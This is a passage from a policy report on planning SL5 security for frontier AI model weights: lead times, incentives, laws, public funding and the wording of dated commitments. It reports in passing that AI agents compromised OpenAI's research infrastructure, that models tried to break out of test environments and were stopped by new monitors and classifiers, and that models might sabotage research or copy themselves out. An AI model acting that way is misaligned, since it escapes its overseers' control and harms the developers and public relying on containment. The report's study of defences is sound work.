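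A new forecast can also move the latest start date faster than any building programme can adjust. When Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarterly update, the latest start for 33 months of work moved from about March 2027 to about September 2025. A planner relying on his forecast would have gone from almost a year ahead to about seven months late. A developer that sets its start date from one forecast therefore needs some slack, or a plan in case the forecast moves.

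### How much warning a developer gets

Warning time depends on what the developer accepts as a clear sign. Suppose OpenAI reaches its target in March 2028 and needs SL5 that month. It first announced the target publicly in October 2025, about 29 months earlier. A developer that began 33 months of work on the day of the announcement would be unprotected for four months. If it waited instead for the research intern in September 2026, it would have 18 months of warning and be unprotected for 15 months.

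A developer that waits to start work until tests show it already has an automated researcher would go the full 33 months without SL5, or five years on the longer estimate, unless it stopped using the model in the meantime.

A company's announcement of a target is the earliest sign but also the weakest evidence. Companies miss their targets, so an announcement alone is a poor reason to start construction. A working AI research intern is better evidence, but by then almost a year of warning has passed. Developers can gain time by acting on weaker signs if they accept that some of the work may prove unnecessary.

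### Getting SL5 ready without switching it on

Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this problem by splitting the work in two. The developer completes the long-lead items early and switches to full SL5 only when it decides it has to. The authors want this option to exist by 2028 or 2029 and to take no more than six months to activate. The Institute for Security and Technology has also described the target as three to six months, and its staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three months. Nobody has yet made such a switch, so these times are all design goals.

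Once the long-lead items are in place, the unprotected period is activation time minus warning time. The developer then needs six months of warning instead of 33. In the example above, it could wait for the research intern and still have a year to spare.

The option does not let the developer start building later. If activation comes after the 33 months, the latest start is six months earlier than in the table. For a need in March 2028, the developer would have had to start the long-lead items by December 2024 and would have to decide on the switch by September 2027. For a need in June 2030, those dates are March 2027 and December 2029. A developer starting in December 2026 would have the option in September 2029 and SL5 itself in March 2030.

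The developer pays for shielding and chip features years ahead, but it can delay the daily inconvenience to researchers until the evidence is stronger. Nevo makes the same case for building tools that developers may not deploy immediately, since having them available does not by itself slow AI progress.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of how a smaller switch to higher security affects research. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) work that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. The company could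 react within days because the change needed no new buildings or chips. Its researchers could also move to models outside the restrictions, which would be much harder if SL5 covered every model they wanted to study.

A developer can shorten the switch by practising it. By October 2026, Anthropic had run workloads in prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure the loss of productivity. The Task Force also wants researchers to measure how productive people are behind an air gap, according to MATS, and expects developers to need SL5 technology within one to two years. If that timeline is right, an option that arrives in 2029 and takes another six months to activate would come too late.

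### Working on several levels at once

Most developers also have lower levels to finish, and RAND generally advises taking the levels in order, which means the lead times add up. A developer that needs one year to finish SL3, another for SL4 and 33 months for the slow parts of SL5 would finish in September 2031 if it started in December 2026 and did them one after another.

If the developer starts the slow SL5 items immediately and finishes the lower levels in the meantime, it could finish in September 2029. RAND's exception for developers short of time allows this early start only for the slow measures, so the developer would begin talks with chip suppliers now but leave a two-month SL5 procedure until later.

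The exception matters because developers may not have fully completed the lower levels. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved an SL3 rating, since neither was yet secure against AI agents, though it thought their protection of weights alone might be better. The separate tasks also compete for resources. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to speed up general hardening, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The two-year saving in the example is therefore an upper limit. A developer whose security team is fully occupied would have to hire more people before it could save much time.

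### Experts disagree about whether SL5 would work

Counting back from the date protection is needed makes sense only if the finished protection works, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether it would. Some thought SL3 was sufficient, in which case a developer can skip most of the long-lead items. Others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-tier state attack. If so, starting earlier would not help. The case for starting SL5 early depends on both groups being wrong, or on a planner being unable to rule that out.

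The experts also disagreed about individual measures, especially those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer limited access to a few tens of people at most. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested that copy-resistant software interfaces could ease this conflict.

The experts did not agree on which measures are most effective, though they agreed more about which ones belong at each level. This makes it harder for a developer that is already late to decide what to build first.

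They did agree overwhelmingly on two priorities. One was modern, well-implemented security infrastructure that lets a security team monitor and control its systems. The other was confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. In 2024 RAND considered confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. A developer can invest in both without settling the argument about SL5, because both also improve its protection against weaker attackers.

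### The cost of starting too early

A developer that builds early may build the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues expect to change their draft significantly and say new evidence may alter its requirements. They do not know, for example, whether even several encryption devices in series can protect a long-distance link against a state. The answer affects whether a developer can train one model across several sites, and therefore where it should build. Thiergart and colleagues also think SL5 may need an updated version of the US government's rules for secure rooms, with additions for AI data centres.

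The threats may change as well. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network, although many of its defences against states would help. Later versions will probably cover this threat more directly. In 2025 Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users under SL5 at all. A company that built a large SL5 hall for customer traffic could end up with no permitted use for much of the space.

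Chips pose the hardest choice. A developer that specifies their features today may leave out a defence that turns out to matter in 2029, but if it waits for a settled standard, it may miss that generation of chips. It can reduce the risk by asking for general features, such as memory that the chip controls, and leaving as much as possible to updatable software.

Waiting for a better design can leave a developer without protection when it needs it. With a 33-month lead time, moving the start from December 2026 to December 2027 moves completion from September 2029 to September 2030. Halstead's forecast gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If that milestone creates the need for SL5, there is a 60 percent chance that the one-year delay adds at least eight months without protection. In the remaining cases, the delay adds a shorter unprotected period or none, and the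 developer may end up with a better building. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much a theft would cost compared with a rebuild, and there are no reliable figures for that comparison.

The developer can buy in stages. Writing requirements, choosing a site and negotiating with chip suppliers cost far less than construction, and most of that work remains useful if the design changes. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that US agencies and industry run a small secure pilot for already trained models to test feasibility and cost. A pilot could prevent an expensive mistake. It makes sense to continue the design work and supplier negotiations during the pilot, because putting off all other work until it ends would add its length to the lead time.

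### If the latest start has already passed

If this level of security is needed in 2027 or early 2028, the latest start date has already passed, even with a lead time of 33 months. In May 2025, Thiergart said that the field was "probably about three years late" but that developers could still make attacks much more expensive.

Reaching SL4 would be worthwhile because even the leading cyber powers can mount only a handful of top-priority operations. A developer at SL4 should be able to stop most of their standard operations, so a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get in. SL4 would also keep out most criminals and less capable governments, so fewer people could misuse the model or pass it on.

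RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer that shields its data hall but forgets a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server has gained very little. If SL5 cannot be ready in time, complete SL4 protection is probably worth more in the short term than an SL5 building with poorly vetted staff. The slow SL5 work can continue, provided it does not take people away from completing SL4.

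Delaying a theft also has some value. IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. On that estimate, stealing a new leading model would save Chinese developers up to about eight months, and delaying the theft by four months would remove about half of that benefit. Each month could matter more if automated research made progress much faster. Delay would also be more useful against thieves who are further behind.

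The developer also has some control over the date of need, because it can hold back the model that creates the need. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A developer that starts 33 months of work in December 2026 would finish in September 2029. If it would otherwise have an automated researcher in March 2028, it would need to hold that model back for 18 months, almost forty times as long as OpenAI's pause.

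## Whether anything but a written commitment would start the work

Companies have started security work without a written commitment, so the case for promising SL5 years ahead goes too far in assuming that nothing else will start the slow work. Google was still rebuilding its internal network five years after an intrusion in 2009, and in April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work on its security team's initiative. But Google began only after thieves had taken its data, and most of Anthropic's teams had finished within a few months. A substitute for a promise has to start years of work before anyone steals the weights.

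### Why a company might not start

Companies have their own reasons to pay for security, and a simple calculation shows where those reasons run out. Let c be the cost of a protection, p the amount by which it lowers the chance of a theft, L the loss a theft would cause the company, and H the harm to everyone else. The company comes out ahead if

p × L > c

while the world as a whole comes out ahead if

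p × (L + H) > c

Suppose SL5 costs a company $10 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $30 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The company would be spending $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $6 billion, so it has no financial reason to build SL5. The same spending would avoid $26 billion in expected losses for the company and everyone else combined. These figures are invented, but Nevo makes an argument of this form about harm to others in his proposal for IFP.

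Competition also discourages companies from spending on security. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If two developers each have $30 billion a year and only one spends a third of it on security, the other has 50 percent more left for research, chips and products. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons and expected some companies to hold back even if a few spent everything they could.

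Each company also has an internal coordination problem. SL5 needs people who lease and construct buildings, buy chips, and recruit staff, as well as research leads who will change how their teams work. In a large company, these people may have no common manager below the chief executive. Each group can also reasonably wait for the others, since there is little point in vetting staff for a room nobody has agreed to build. Anthropic gives this problem as a reason for publishing its security goals. Many of the goals need people in different departments to coordinate "across reporting lines", and the company hopes that making a goal public will push them to do so.

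A promise by a single company helps most with this internal problem. It helps less with harm to outsiders, because it changes the company's calculation only if breaking it is expensive. In the example above, the company would need to expect a broken promise to cost it more than $4 billion in lost customers, staff or reputation. A promise also does nothing to slow a rival that has made none. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a competitor had crossed its own. Painter is policy director at METR, which helped devise safety frameworks in early 2023 and advises companies on writing them.

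Painter did see one way a promise could help with competition. A developer that has written down the rules it thinks everyone should follow can show them to a government and explain that it cannot follow them alone. The government then has a draft to work from. This only helps if the developer openly admits that it is no longer managing the risk, and Painter worried that companies might pretend they still were.

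### What a promise can change inside a company

Painter says that before a company has a framework, its leaders tend to see model development as the source of new products and security as worthwhile but unrelated. A framework connects the two. If the next model cannot go ahead without a given protection, the security team can hold up the whole company, so the head of research has a reason to ask whether that team has enough people.

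A written commitment with a date could affect budgets, hiring and the standing of security staff. It gives the finance department a year in which the money has to be available, and it turns a general wish for better security into specific jobs to fill. It also strengthens the head of security's position in arguments with product teams, because neglecting security may now cause the delay those teams want to avoid.

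The evidence for these effects is thin. Painter said he had seen frameworks bring attention, hiring and resources to security that he doubted would otherwise have come. He was well placed to see this, but he named no company and gave no figures, and his organisation had a stake in the idea. Anthropic, judging its own policy, likewise believes that its framework was an effective forcing function for its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Neither account isolates the effect on budgets or on the standing of security staff, and neither concerns a shielded building or a new chip.

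Hiring figures also do not show whether the work would have started without a written commitment. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, during the two years in which its security team grew to a few dozen people. Some of that growth may have come from the framework and some from the ordinary needs of a fast-growing company.

A promise also doesn't give a company staff it lacks. Painter mentioned developers with fewer than 30 employees that had reached the frontier of AI research. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might require the entire team to stop all other work. For a company that small, cheaper security tools would probably help more than a stricter promise.

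### Incidents

In December 2009 Google discovered that attackers in China had broken into its corporate systems and taken intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, had also hit at least twenty other large companies. Like most companies at the time, Google trusted computers inside its network more than those outside it, so an intruder who got in could reach much of the network.

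Google replaced this arrangement with BeyondCorp, a system that does not trust a request just because it comes from the company's network. Every request has to come from a known person using a known device in good condition. Google had to build an inventory of its devices, put a checkpoint in front of its internal applications and move employees over gradually so they could keep working. The move was still under way when Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google published a description of the system in December 2014.

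Aurora is therefore good evidence that a company can do years of expensive security work without promising it to anyone, but it is weaker evidence about SL5. Google could keep selling its products after the theft and make another theft harder, whereas a developer cannot recall stolen weights. BeyondCorp also changed software, devices and working practices, which a company can do in stages, and it involved no shielded halls.

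An incident can still start the work early enough if the thief takes something of limited value. A developer that loses a weak model in 2026 might begin the work that protects a far more dangerous one in 2029. But it has to notice the theft. Ladish said that most state attacks go undetected, citing leaked NSA records that list targets, most of which never appear among publicly disclosed breaches. He expected that state attackers had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies by early 2024. If he was right, those thefts prompted no public response because nobody outside knew about them.

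Known breaches do not always lead to a rebuild on Google's scale either. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its AI designs. The next year, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Both cases worried lawmakers, but the article describes no comparable rebuild at either company.

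Anthropic's 2026 effort differs from the other cases because it began before the incidents that made the news. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that the old access controls were no longer suitable, and new infrastructure kept adding to the work. The team made strengthening these defences a single goal that could take precedence over other work, including research.

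About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. Fortune (2026) also reported the engineers' transfer and its April start.

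That was a large sacrifice for a company in a race, and it counts against the idea that developers never act until something goes wrong. It is less clear that Anthropic acted without a written goal, because its Frontier Safety Roadmap had contained a broad hardening goal since February. The August post credits the security team's assessment of the threat and does not mention the roadmap as a cause, but the two may have reinforced each other.

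The effort also shows how urgent work can displace slow work. Anthropic may well have been right in May to postpone its research on extreme security in favour of general hardening, since an isolated network is of little use to a company with hundreds of unnecessary accounts that can read its weights. But a company that keeps making the same reasonable choice will never start work on the buildings and chips.

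The responses to the July incidents were even faster. Anthropic built a classifier, an automated filter that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test environment, and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. According to Fortune, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they have not resolved the alert in that time. These changes are useful, but none of them takes years to put in place.

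### Commercial interest in secrecy

Companies have some reason to protect their weights, which are extremely valuable property. Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough to get developers to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5.

Ladish's own talk contains a good example of what markets can do. In the five to ten years before it, phone makers had added security chips that check the software at startup and handle much of the encryption. An attacker who takes over the rest of the phone still does not get into the security chip. Designing such hardware takes years, and Apple and Google did it largely to sell better phones. Ladish wanted similar chips to protect model weights.

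Phone buyers, however, suffer directly when somebody breaks into their phones, and they can choose another brand. The people who would suffer most from stolen weights may never have been the developer's customers. AI customers also care mainly about their own data, so chip companies have a reason to sell encryption that keeps a cloud provider from reading it, and Blackwell chips already have some. Chip companies have less reason to defend against a spy who opens up the chip, and commercial suppliers leave that protection out of their designs.

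The private incentive could become much stronger if AI research becomes automated. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a frontier model's value to come from doing research inside the company and less from serving customers. A theft would then give a rival the company's main source of progress. Isolation would also cost less, since a model that never serves the public doesn't need an internet connection. In the earlier calculation, L rises and c falls, so a developer might want SL5 purely for its own benefit.

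A company that begins when its internal models become that valuable still has years of construction ahead of it, so it has to start earlier, based on a forecast of its own success. Developers act on such forecasts when they order chips and data centres, but they may lack a comparable reason to pay for shielding that brings in no revenue if the forecast is wrong. Nevo expects attackers to gain from any delay, because they can use new AI tools immediately while defenders have to evaluate, approve and coordinate them first.

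### Government customers

A government that buys AI services can refuse to buy from an insecure supplier, and there is some evidence that AI companies care about this. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. The measures were secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had a long lead time. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as ad hoc.

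Federal purchases may be too small to pay for SL5. Nevo cites a value of $4.6 billion for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023, up almost 1,200 percent in a year. Even if frontier developers had received all of it, that would be less than one percent of the $670 billion that America's largest technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. Federal demand has probably grown since 2023, but a developer with hundreds of millions of other users can do without the government as a customer if its security requirements are too demanding.

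Contract terms also tend to protect only the customer's copy of a model. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6, for example, sets rules for cloud systems that hold its classified information. A developer can install a model in such a system and keep the same weights on its ordinary commercial servers, where a thief would look first. To protect the model, the government would have to set conditions for every copy, including those the developer uses for research.

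It would also need a standard to put in the contract. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data centre standards do not define model weights, training runs or checkpoints (copies saved during training) as critical data. The links between AI chips also have no point where an operator can inspect traffic and enforce rules. Developers and data centre operators therefore have to treat an AI facility like a traditional one or improvise their own controls.

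Government customers could help most with vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts among the ways a developer might get government help with vetting, help that the company's own promise can't provide. An agency that wants a frontier model for secret work could sponsor clearances for the employees who handle it. It is much less certain that the agency could sponsor everyone who handles the same weights elsewhere.

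### Legal duties

A law can require security work before a theft happens, and it can apply to every large developer at once, so a careful company need not fall behind a careless one. Three recent measures contain security duties, but none requires protection against top state attackers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

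| Measure | Security duty | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Set a security goal and put in place measures that meet it | Outsiders other than states, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects |
| California's SB 53 | Describe and follow practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification | Anyone inside or outside the company, with no stated level of skill or resources |
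| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |

Under the European code, a developer has to plan for state attackers only if it counts them among the threats it expects. A developer could hardly claim that no state is interested in its best model. But expecting ordinary state operations calls for something like SL4, and the code does not say when a developer must assume that a state has made it a top-priority target.

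The code requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that passes the next tier of risk in their framework, and to describe the protections they would need once they reach it. A regulator could compare that date with the time it takes to build those protections. But the code does not require this comparison, so a developer can forecast a dangerous model for 2028 and list a protection it could not finish before 2030.

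California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This strengthens a written promise, because breaking it becomes illegal as well as embarrassing, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far too little to change a decision about a building that costs billions. European fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A fine that large could affect the decision if the regulator could show that the law required the protection.

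Other laws already affect data centres before they are built. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to consider several federal rules before they buy equipment or open a site, including reviews of foreign investment and land purchases, a Justice Department programme on data security, and export controls. These rules may lead a company to choose another site or investor, which is the kind of early influence that SL5 needs. But none of them requires a building that an intelligence service cannot eavesdrop on.

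US officials have come closer to regulating the security of weights themselves. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, export control rules the government proposed earlier would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. The article urged the new administration to consider similar requirements, but such a rule would still not cover models kept in the United States. A law could start the slow work by setting a date for building SL5 facilities or buying suitable chips, but none of these measures sets one.

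### Public money

The government could also do the work itself. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) mainly argues that Washington must take responsibility for the security of frontier developers and stop treating it as a private business decision. Nevo's IFP proposal is the most detailed plan for doing that.

Nevo wants the National Security Council and the White House science office to coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint across defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies. It would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and continuing security operations. For the facilities, the departments of defence and energy and the government's AI standards centre would first study what an SL5 data centre requires, including who would have legal authority over it and how it would operate.

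One of the two departments would then fund the small pilot facilities. These would test individual protections and train staff, and could also handle sensitive government work. If the pilots succeeded, the government would build full-scale sites with AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and specialist builders. It would own the sites and operate them through partnerships like those that run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

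RAND's August 2026 design fits the pilot stage well, and a government could start there before anyone solves the harder problem of training new models in isolation. Nevo also argues that each part of his plan is worth doing on its own. An agency could begin the feasibility study or improve the security of AI software before the White House agrees to the rest.

Public funding would address both of Nevo's reasons for doubting companies. Taxpayers would pay for a protection that mostly benefits the public, and no developer would lose ground by paying for it alone. The government can also supply expertise that companies cannot buy. Ladish argues for involving it because only state-level attackers can test whether a defence would stop a state. The best commercial testers are less skilled and cannot legally plant spies or break into suppliers. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA,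 the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems, using methods that include undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. The testers would also use insider credentials to check the defences against rogue employees. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Ladish also had serious doubts about relying on government. Attackers have broken into US agencies too, including the NSA and the FBI. Bureaucracy slows difficult technical work, and public salaries make it hard to recruit the best engineers, many of whom already work for technology companies. He worried about giving a government exclusive control over such a powerful technology. He therefore preferred a partnership, though he had no clear plan for one and left open whether it would mean partial nationalisation.

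Nevo's sprint is better suited to starting work before a theft than any of the incidents or existing laws. But it is still a proposal, and somebody has to start it. Full-scale construction needs tens of billions of dollars, which Congress would have to approve for a threat that may not yet have caused a public disaster. A three-year sprint that began in January 2027 would end in January 2030, and the largest buildings might still be under construction. A developer that had delayed its own preparations in the hope of government help would then have neither the preparations nor the help.

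### Shared standards

The SL5 Task Force has already started some of the preparatory work, including the mock data centres that MATS describes, without a binding promise from any company. About 100 people joined its technical track, including government specialists, data centre operators and security engineers from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief at Google DeepMind, though they note that taking part does not imply endorsement.

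The work has begun to reach official bodies. At a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026), Thiergart was due to present the SL5 draft, and Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present a standard for SL3. A government contract or a future law could eventually refer to a standard that NIST had examined, though a place on the agenda does not mean that NIST has adopted either one.

A shared standard is especially useful for chips. A supplier may reasonably ignore five developers who each ask for a different security feature, but if they all ask for the same one, it can spread the design cost over far more sales. Each developer is also at less of a disadvantage to the others, because the feature becomes part of a chip that everyone buys. Painter found that companies writing their frameworks had plenty of security expertise and mainly wanted to know what others were committing to, which suggests that many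 would find it easier to move together.

But the standard is voluntary, and even the Institute for Security and Technology expects SL5 to arrive too late on the default path. Joining a working group takes a few engineers' time, while building a Red Zone takes far more, and no company has to do it. Chip companies also need customers before they will redesign an accelerator. Developers could become those customers by signing a joint purchase agreement now, which would start the slow part of the work even if they made no public promise about SL5.

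## Writing a commitment that starts long-lead work

A developer that promises to reach SL5 has to word the promise so that it starts long-lead work, such as ordering a chip or hiring a vetting team. The promise "We will reach SL5 before automating AI research" doesn't require anyone at the company to do anything this year. Whether a promise starts work depends on what triggers it, what exactly the company promises and how firmly, how much the company publishes, and who may change the text.

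### A capability trigger or a calendar date

Safety frameworks mostly rely on commitments triggered by a model's capabilities, which Holden Karnofsky calls "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, if a model can coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights.

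Such a commitment is attractive mainly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same text. Someone who expects the capability next year gets the protections soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. Developers can skip the expensive measures for models without the capability, and the people who design tests know what to look for. Karnofsky also expects triggers to help with planning, because a company that expects the capability in N years can work out what its security team needs by then. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, also from 2024, he proposed six capabilities that could deserve this kind of advance preparation.

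But the trigger alone does not oblige the company to act on its estimate of N. Karnofsky accepts that dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly while key protections take a long time to develop. His partial answer is a buffer, so that the commitment applies once tests suggest the capability is near.

For SL5 the buffer would have to be enormous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, a speed-up factor of 2. Suppose the excess over 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumes for coding uplift. The excess 33 months before the threshold would then be

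1 / 2^(33/5) ≈ 0.01

so the trigger would have to go off at a speed-up of about 1 percent. No existing test could reliably detect that, given that estimates of today's coding uplift run from 1.04 to 2. Anthropic dropped even a fixed sixfold buffer from its policy in 2024, on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be.

The long-lead items therefore need calendar dates, counted back from when the company will need them. A date can turn out wrong, and the company may finish a shielded hall years before it has a model to put in it. A trigger is still useful for the final switch to SL5, which the Task Force wants developers to complete in six months. On the same assumption, the trigger would have to be set at a speed-up of about 1.4 to leave six months, and a developer might be able to measure that.

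### A promised result or promised steps

A developer that commits to resisting top-tier state attacks is promising a result, which leaves it free to adopt better methods. Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that particular attackers will not succeed. A developer working from version 0.1 of a standard has good reason to want the same flexibility.

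Outsiders can't check the result. RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most top-tier attacks, and most state thefts probably go unnoticed, so a year without a known theft proves little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi also objects that Anthropic will presumably judge the strength of its own argument.

Steps are easier to check than results. For example, a checker can confirm whether a company sent its chip requirements to the supplier. But a company can complete every step and still have a weak system, or keep paying for a step after research has shown it to be useless. It makes sense to promise steps, state the result each one serves, and let the company substitute another step if an outside checker agrees that it serves the same purpose.

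Some steps can also include a test. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to try to extract data from their own enclaves. A failed break-in by competent testers is better evidence of the promised security than a certificate showing that the work was completed.

### A binding promise or a dated goal

Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will openly grade its progress and try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. A company can set more ambitious goals on these terms. If it instead bound itself to stop research until SL5 was ready, it might face a years-long pause, and its staff would have a strong incentive to find that the latest model had not quite crossed the threshold.

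thezvi's reply is that Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes, so readers have only their trust in the company to go on. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." This matters especially for slow work, because a company can let a 2029 goal slip in 2027 without any visible consequence.

Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In the Carnegie Endowment paper he suggests an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival without such commitments is close to building more capable models. That exception is reasonable for a promise to pause, but not for a promise to send a specification to a chip supplier, because sending one doesn't slow research.

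A drafter can use this difference by making the early steps binding with no escape clause, since they are cheap and largely within the company's control. Construction can remain a goal with a target date until the board approves the money, and then become binding. The escape clause would apply only to the promise to hold back a model. A large developer that puts the binding steps in its safety framework could also face a penalty under California's SB 53 for skipping them.

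### What to publish

An attacker could learn from a full public account of SL5 preparations which building to watch and which employees to approach. Anthropic publishes only a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, get the complete version. Employees can object if the public version is misleading, but far fewer people should see a site plan or a list of the model weights' custodians.

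An outside reviewer can fill the gap. Anthropic has rules for outside review of its risk reports, which must cover changed or missed roadmap goals. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. They must have no financial interest in the company. The review is compulsory only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) page, the Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, and it approves the reviewers.

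A developer could borrow most of this for SL5 but would need different reviewers. Anthropic looks for people who know how to test models for dangerous capabilities, whereas SL5 reviewers would have to understand shielded rooms, chip security and staff vetting. The developer could publish each milestone, its date, its owner's job title, the approved budget and the reviewer's verdict, while keeping the location, the suppliers and the names of vetted staff private.

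### Who may change the text, and on what notice

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for publishing imperfect commitments early and revising them often, as technology companies release a basic product and improve it. He thinks the alternative is to wait for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. He advises critics to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

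Frequent revision suits software filters, which a company can replace within a month, better than it suits chips and buildings. The rules for amending a commitment to chips or buildings should become stricter once the company has placed an order.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. thezvi won't call something a commitment unless the procedure for changing it is at least slower and clearer than this.

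One workable rule lets the head of security strengthen a milestone immediately but requires a board vote and 90 days' public notice to weaken or postpone one. The notice would give the reason, the new completion date and how much longer the company expects to go without protection. Ninety days gives employees and the checker time to object without adding much to a 33-month programme. The company should also keep the old wording online, as Anthropic does in *Previous goals* (2026), so that readers can compare the versions.

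### One promise turned into five milestones

The following example is constructed for illustration, and no developer has made this commitment. It begins with the promise to reach SL5 before automating AI research. Work starts in December 2026 and takes 33 months. A more useful wording would be:

> By September 2029 we will be able to switch to SL5 within six months. We will begin the switch when one of our models could speed up AI research by a factor of 1.4. If a model could double the speed of AI research, we will run it only under SL5.

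The five milestones come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The dates, owners, staff numbers and consequences are invented.

| Due | Milestone | Owner | Evidence of completion | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3, March 2027 | The chip contract contains the SL5 security features | Head of hardware purchasing | Signed contract, and the supplier's confirmation that it can still change the design | Within 30 days the board chooses another supplier or a software workaround, and publishes the new finish date |
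| Month 12, December 2027 | Every job has a sensitivity level, and 12 people have passed SenL-5 vetting | Head of personnel security | The checker inspects a sample of files | Nobody new gets standing access to weights until vetting catches up |
| Month 24, December 2028 | The first Red Zone is ready for use | Head of data centres | An outside inspector tests the shielding and times the guards' response | The company leases no more unshielded space for research |
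| Month 27, March 2029 | A sample of the new chips passes its tests | Head of hardware security | The host cannot read protected memory, attestation works, and the chips reject unsigned firmware | The company refuses the delivery |
| Month 33, September 2029 | A weight enclave runs real work and withstands an attempt to remove the weights | Chief security officer | Report by outside testers | No model past the threshold runs until a repeat test succeeds |

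The chip contract comes first because the company cannot add the features later. The two years between contract and delivery are the least certain part of the timetable, and the company would have to confirm them with the supplier before publishing anything. If the supplier needs three years, the company should say so at the start and move the final date.

Twelve people are enough to keep two of them in the Red Zone around the clock, with some allowance for holidays and sickness, but too few to escort several hundred researchers. The vetting target would have to rise if the final standard keeps its strict escort rule.

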